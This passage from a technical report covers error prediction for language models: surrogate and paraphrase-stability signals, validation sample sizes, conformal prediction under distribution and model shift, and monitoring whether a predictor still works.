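| Surrogate's verdict on the target's action | Zhao and colleagues | 0 | None for a verdict, some for a combined score | 0.72–0.92 (unnamed closed models) | 0.68–0.91, stated confidence |
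| Formula fitted on another model's replies | Pedapati and colleagues | About 24 | 250–1,000, from the other model | 0.89–0.95 (GPT-4) | 0.86–0.94, best score without fitting |
| Predictor trained on many models' answers | Xiao and colleagues | 0 | About 80,000 | 0.87 and 0.89 (open models only) | 0.81 and 0.86, trained on the target alone |
| Disagreement with other models | Hamidieh and colleagues | 1 | None | 0.70 (GPT-4o), 0.58 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.59 and 0.53, resampling |
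| Surrogate's internal values | None here | 0 | Some | Untested on closed models | – |

The AUROCs in different rows cannot be used to rank the designs because they come from different questions and grading methods. The last column better shows what each design adds. For closed targets, the gain over a simple alternative was usually a few hundredths. It was larger where the alternative performed close to chance, as with GPT-4o on SimpleQA or the unnamed agents that repeated the same command almost every time.

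The named closed models are also old. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 date from 2023, GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025. The agents in Zhao and colleagues' study may be more recent, but they are unnamed, so nobody can tell how much they differ from the model a user has today.

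## Testing the predictor before relying on it

Published results for error predictors come from other people's questions and mostly from older models, so anyone relying on a predictor has to test it on their own questions and target model. The same test works whether the predictor is the target's own stability or a surrogate's, because only the model answering the question variants changes.

1. Draw questions at random from those that the system will really receive, and establish the right answers.
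2. Write down the kinds of variant, the score, the rule for unreadable replies and the error rate that the user can tolerate.
3. Set some of the questions aside as a test set, keeping all variants and near-duplicates of a question on the same side of the split.
4. Use the remaining questions to choose the threshold and to fit any formula the predictor needs.
5. Grade the target's answers to the test questions without looking at the scores.
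6. Apply the threshold to the test set once, and count the errors it catches and the right answers it flags.

The questions should come from the intended use, because a mixture of easy and hard questions can make stability look more informative than it is among questions of equal difficulty. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark for error predictors, follows a similar plan. It splits 11,383 MMLU-Pro questions into fixed parts for fitting, selection and testing, and uses 5,761 questions from another benchmark to check whether a predictor still works on unfamiliar material. One of its measures is the share of questions a model can answer while its error rate stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%. This measure is more useful than AUROC to someone who already knows what error rate they can accept.

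A few grading mistakes can change the result. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the study, in which the software had recorded 71 refusals by DeepSeek-R1 as confident answers and scored them as errors. This made the model look more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. Automatic matching had also marked correct answers as errors because of differences in notation. Of the 168 errors it recorded on one group of questions, one regrading found that 83 were correct answers, and a stricter one found 73. A person should read every recorded error in the test set, since there are usually few enough to make this feasible.

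### What stability adds to cheaper signals

A predictor can pass this test and still not be worth running, because something cheaper might have found the same errors. Once the questions have been graded, at least four other signals cost almost nothing: the target's past error rate on the topic, the length of the question, the confidence that the target states in its reply, and the surrogate's past accuracy on the topic. The user can fit one formula to these four signals and a second formula to the same four plus stability, then compare them on the test set:

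gain = AUROC(baselines + stability) − AUROC(baselines)

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) provides a good template for this comparison, although it measures the gain from a model's internal values rather than from stability. Li, Ma and Wang tested two open models on two cybersecurity tasks, recalling the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness and answering multiple-choice questions. Their baseline combined the prompt, the text and form of the answer, the model's word probabilities, and agreement among answers resampled without rewording the prompt.

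| Model and task | Baseline AUROC | Internal values alone | Both together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

On the identifier task, Qwen's internal values added only 0.002 to the baseline's AUROC, although they had an AUROC of 0.944 by themselves. Reporting only the 0.944 would have made them look more useful than they were. The gain also depends on how thorough the baseline is. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers, and when Li and colleagues added the full explanation to the baseline, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. A weak baseline would also exaggerate the value of answer stability.

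Li and colleagues kept all replies to the same prompt on one side of each split, fitted everything on the training side, and compared both predictors on the same test questions. They also checked that the baseline, which combined signals, was no worse than its best single signal, within a margin of 0.02 set before they saw the labels. Without this check, stability could have seemed to help only because the baseline was badly built.

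Difficulty can be a strong baseline. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports an average AUROC of about 0.84 across 15 models for a predictor that uses ratings of what each question demands. The test questions were similar to those used to fit the predictor, so the AUROC might be lower on other questions. Still, a user with enough graded answers should train such a predictor before paying for variants.

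### How many errors the test needs

AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so when the target is accurate, the estimate's precision depends mainly on the number of wrong answers. Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a formula that predicts a rare illness. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 cases of the predicted outcome, and ideally 200 or more. Here the predicted outcome is an error by the target. If the target is 97% accurate, a test needs about 3,300 questions to include 100 errors.

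Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, regard such rules as a starting point and recommend calculating the sample size from the expected results. For a predictor with a true AUROC of 0.70, the formula they use for its standard error (due to Newcombe) gives these approximate 95% intervals:

| Target's accuracy | Questions | Errors | 95% interval for AUROC |
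|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 100 | 0.65–0.75 |
| 97% | 1,000 | 30 | 0.61–0.79 |
| 97% | 3,333 | 100 | 0.65–0.75 |

The first and last rows have the same interval, although the last test uses more than three times as many questions. With only 30 errors, the interval covers almost the whole range from a poor predictor to a fairly good one. The proportion of errors caught is equally uncertain. If a predictor catches 70 of 100, the interval for the true proportion is 60% to 78%, but if it catches 21 of 30, the interval is 52% to 83%.

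A difference between two predictors on the same questions is easier to estimate, because an unusual set of questions affects both. Li and colleagues measured an AUROC gain of 0.039 for Llama, with an interval of 0.026 to 0.052, on about 1,750 questions. They calculated the interval by repeatedly sampling whole questions at random from their data and recalculating both AUROCs each time. A user testing stability should also sample whole questions, because five variants of one question are not five independent tests.

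Cacioli's study shows how easily a verdict on a model can change when there are few errors. He asked 20 models to answer 452 two-option questions and then to keep or withdraw each answer. His "validity screen" checks, without rewording or resampling, whether these decisions track correctness. On the full set of questions, 15 models passed, one failed and four were undecided. He then repeated the screen on 1,000 random halves of each model's questions. Only six of the 20 models got their original verdict in at least 90% of the halves. DeepSeek V3.2 got it in 49%, and the small model Gemma 3 1B in 27%.

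Some verdicts were undecided because the models made too few errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, but under the screen's rules, 24 errors are too few to establish blanket confidence. Even a model that kept every wrong answer would need to make 35 errors, and one that kept 95% of them would need 139. Ten of the 20 models made fewer than 35. Cacioli therefore advises planning a test around the expected number of errors.

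He also found that the choice of threshold could change whether a model passed the screen. In a separate test, 33 models rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Of these, 24 failed with a threshold of 50 because nearly all their ratings were above it, but 28 or 29 passed with a threshold of 90 or 95. Someone who tries several thresholds on the test set and reports the best one will often find a predictor that seems to work, so the threshold has to be chosen using other questions or before the test.

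### A case with 1,000 questions

Suppose a target answers 1,000 test questions and gets 100 wrong. A surrogate gives inconsistent answers to the variants of 400 of these questions, and the target gets 70 of those 400 wrong.

| | Questions | Target's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate wavers (flagged) | 400 | 70 | 17.5% |
| Surrogate is stable | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

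Flagging the 400 questions catches 70% of the errors, and accuracy on the other 600 is 95%, compared with 90% overall. But 330 of the 400 flagged answers are right. As a yes-or-no score, the flag has an AUROC of 0.67, which is typical of published results for stability.

This predictor is good enough for deciding which answers to check first. A person with time to check 400 answers would find 70 errors among the flagged ones and about 40 in a random selection. The predictor is not good enough for rejecting flagged answers automatically, since more than four out of five of them are correct. It is also unsuitable for accepting the other 600 unchecked in a task where one error in 20 is too many, because they contain 30 errors, which would include any stable errors that the two models share.

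Whether the flag should change what a user does depends on how bad an error is compared with the effort of a check. If a check always finds and corrects a wrong answer, checking a flagged answer is worthwhile when an error is more than 1/0.175, or about 5.7, times as bad as the effort of a check. For an unflagged answer, the figure is 1/0.05, or 20. The flag is useful only between these values, because below 5.7 no answer is worth checking and above 20 every answer is.

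If a baseline that flags the 400 questions from the topics with the worst past error rates would have caught 65 errors, the surrogate's variants have found only five more. Combining the two signals might still work better than using either alone, and the comparison of AUROCs would show whether it does.

The alternative is to give the variants to the target. With five variants per question, this takes 5,000 extra calls to the target, while using the surrogate takes none. It would probably raise fewer false alarms, because a strong model changes its answer on fewer questions than a weak one. Suppose the target changes its answer on 200 questions, and 70 of its errors are among them. A person would then find the same number of errors with 200 checks instead of 400, so every 25 extra calls would save one check. Those calls almost certainly cost less than a check by a lawyer or a doctor, but if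 the check is one call to a more expensive model, the surrogate may be the better choice.

A user can also combine the two methods by testing the target on variants of only the 400 flagged questions. This takes 2,000 extra calls instead of 5,000 and could remove many of the false alarms, but it can't catch the 30 errors that the surrogate didn't flag.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a single answer, using a threshold chosen so that a stated percentage of the sets will contain the right answer. Researchers call the share of sets that contain the right answer "coverage", but this report uses "set coverage" because "coverage" in selective prediction means the share of questions answered.

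For multiple-choice questions, the usual method works as follows:

1. Take n questions with known answers, called the calibration questions.
2. Give each option a score for how poorly it fits, such as 1 minus the model's probability for it.
3. Sort the scores of the n right answers from lowest to highest.
4. For a permitted failure rate α, use as the threshold the score at position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
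5. For a new question, return every option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration questions and a failure rate of 10%, k is 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.80. The set for a new question includes every option with a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives Canberra 0.70, Sydney 0.25 and Melbourne 0.05, the set contains Canberra and Sydney, so the user knows the question needs checking.

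The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 calibration questions, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The chance that it is among the lowest 90 is therefore 90%, and ties can only raise it. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though poor probabilities lead to larger sets.

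The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over questions. The true set coverage of a particular threshold is usually between about 83% and 95% if it is based on 99 questions, and between about 88% and 92% if it is based on 999.

Even if 90% of all sets contain the right answer, the sets with only one answer can be wrong more than 10% of the time. Suppose that of 1,000 sets, 600 contain one answer and 80 of these are wrong, while 20 of the other 400 leave out the right answer. Coverage is exactly 90%, but a user who accepts only the single answers has an error rate of 13%. The user should therefore measure the accuracy of the single answers separately.

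A user who can see only text could replace an option's probability with the share of variants that return it. But if the target makes a stable error, the right answer never appears and gets the worst possible score. If this happens on more than about 10% of the calibration questions, 90% coverage requires a threshold so loose that every set contains every option, which still satisfies the guarantee but makes the sets useless.

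### Adding paraphrases

Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, change the score so that the set depends less on the wording of the question. They write up to six paraphrases of each question and average the scores of each option over them:

S(x, y) = (1/m) Σ [1 − P(y | x′_i)]

where x′_1 to x′_m are the paraphrases of question x, and P is the probability of option y. In the main version, P comes from a small neural network that they train on the target's internal values and graded questions. This version therefore needs an open target, although the paper also describes an extension for models that users can reach only through an interface.

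The experiment used Qwen3-8B and five multiple-choice benchmarks with six options per question. The threshold came from the original questions, but the test questions were paraphrases, as when users word their requests differently from test questions. The target for set coverage was 90%.

| Source of the probabilities | Paraphrases averaged | Set coverage | Average set size | Options that enter or leave the set after rewording |
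|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B's own output | No | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B's own output | Yes | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Trained network | No | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| Trained network | Yes | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

Most of the improvement came from the trained network, which chose the right option for 80% of the reworded questions, compared with 66% for Qwen3-8B's own output. Averaging over paraphrases then made the sets slightly smaller and less sensitive to wording. Without the network, averaging made the sets more sensitive to wording and lowered coverage to 86%. Comparing only the first and last rows would therefore overstate how much the paraphrases helped.

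Rewording only the test questions breaks the argument about ranks, because they no longer come from the same source as the calibration questions. Xin and colleagues restore the guarantee by also assuming that paraphrasing a paraphrase produces the same wordings, with the same frequencies, as paraphrasing the original. This is unlikely to be exactly true, because the original question may contain slang or an ambiguity that the first paraphrase removes and a second won't bring back.

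### When the questions or the model change

The standard guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that swapping calibration questions with new ones would not change any probabilities. New kinds of question can violate this assumption. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) calibrated 16 open models on one subject and tested them on another, using all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. The target set coverage was 90%, but every model fell well below that on some pairs, and several were below 90% on more than half of them.

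Their remedy gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. They train a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and give a larger weight to calibration questions that it can't easily distinguish from new ones. This raised set coverage but made the sets somewhat larger. The user needs a batch of the new questions in advance, but not their answers.

A change in the model can break the assumption even if the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small open models at different temperatures and levels of numerical compression, which saves memory. On MMLU-Pro, set coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration and use had the same settings. It averaged 63.9% when the settings differed, and 50.8% with the worst calibration setting for each model. On a set of commands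 for mobile phones, coverage fell by only a few percentage points on average.

Part of the loss on MMLU-Pro occurs because a lower temperature concentrates the probability on the leading option. A right answer in second place might have a probability of 0.15 at a high temperature and stay in the set, but fall to 0.02 at a low temperature and drop out. The temperatures in the experiment ranged from 0.5 to 2.0, a larger change than most providers would make without notice. Doula and Mühlhäuser did not test a change in the weights, as in a model update, but their results show that a threshold can fail even when the weights are the same.

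Users of a closed model may not know when it has changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals, with 800 short requests each time, and compares the replies with earlier ones. In tests on self-hosted models, it detected a new model version, different serving software and numerical compression at the next check, but it needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In a November 2025 test of the open model Kimi-K2 at several providers, one provider's replies changed at nearly every check, while those from the model's developer never did.

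Such an alarm does not measure how much the predictor has worsened. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard indicators detected a shift in all eight, but the loss of set coverage ranged from under 1% to over 70%, and the indicators' values were almost unrelated to the size of the loss. In the tasks with the worst failures, the models' confidence in their wrong predictions rose. These were not language models, but the finding is a reason to repeat the test with graded answers after an alarm.

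Repeating the test after the target model is updated takes fewer queries with a surrogate. The surrogate's answers to the test questions are still valid, so the user only has to collect and grade one new answer from the target for each question. Testing the target's own stability requires asking it every variant again. With either method, the old test set may no longer be large enough if the update makes the target more accurate. If accuracy rises from 90% to 97%, for example, the target will make about 30 errors on 1,000 questions instead of 100.

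### Signs that a predictor has stopped working

Between full tests, the user can grade a small random sample of answers. In the 1,000-question case, 5% of the unflagged answers were wrong, so a monthly sample of 200 unflagged answers should contain about ten errors. A count of 17 or more would occur in only about 2% of months if the true error rate stayed at 5%, but in about 80% of months if it doubled to 10%.

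The following signs should lead to a new test:

- The graded sample contains clearly more errors among unflagged answers than the original test did.
- Flagged answers are no longer wrong more often than unflagged ones.
- The share of questions flagged changes a lot. With a fixed surrogate, this means that the questions have changed. With the target's own stability, either the questions or the model may have changed.
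- Refusals or unreadable replies become more common, which can change a stability score even if the answers stay the same.
- Conformal sets become much larger or smaller, or contain the right answer less often than promised.
- The provider announces a new version, or a monitor detects a change in the replies.
- A cheap baseline, such as the topic's past error rate, now finds as many errors as the predictor does.

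A fall in the number of flags may mean that the target has improved or that it has started to repeat its errors more consistently. Distinguishing the two requires graded answers.
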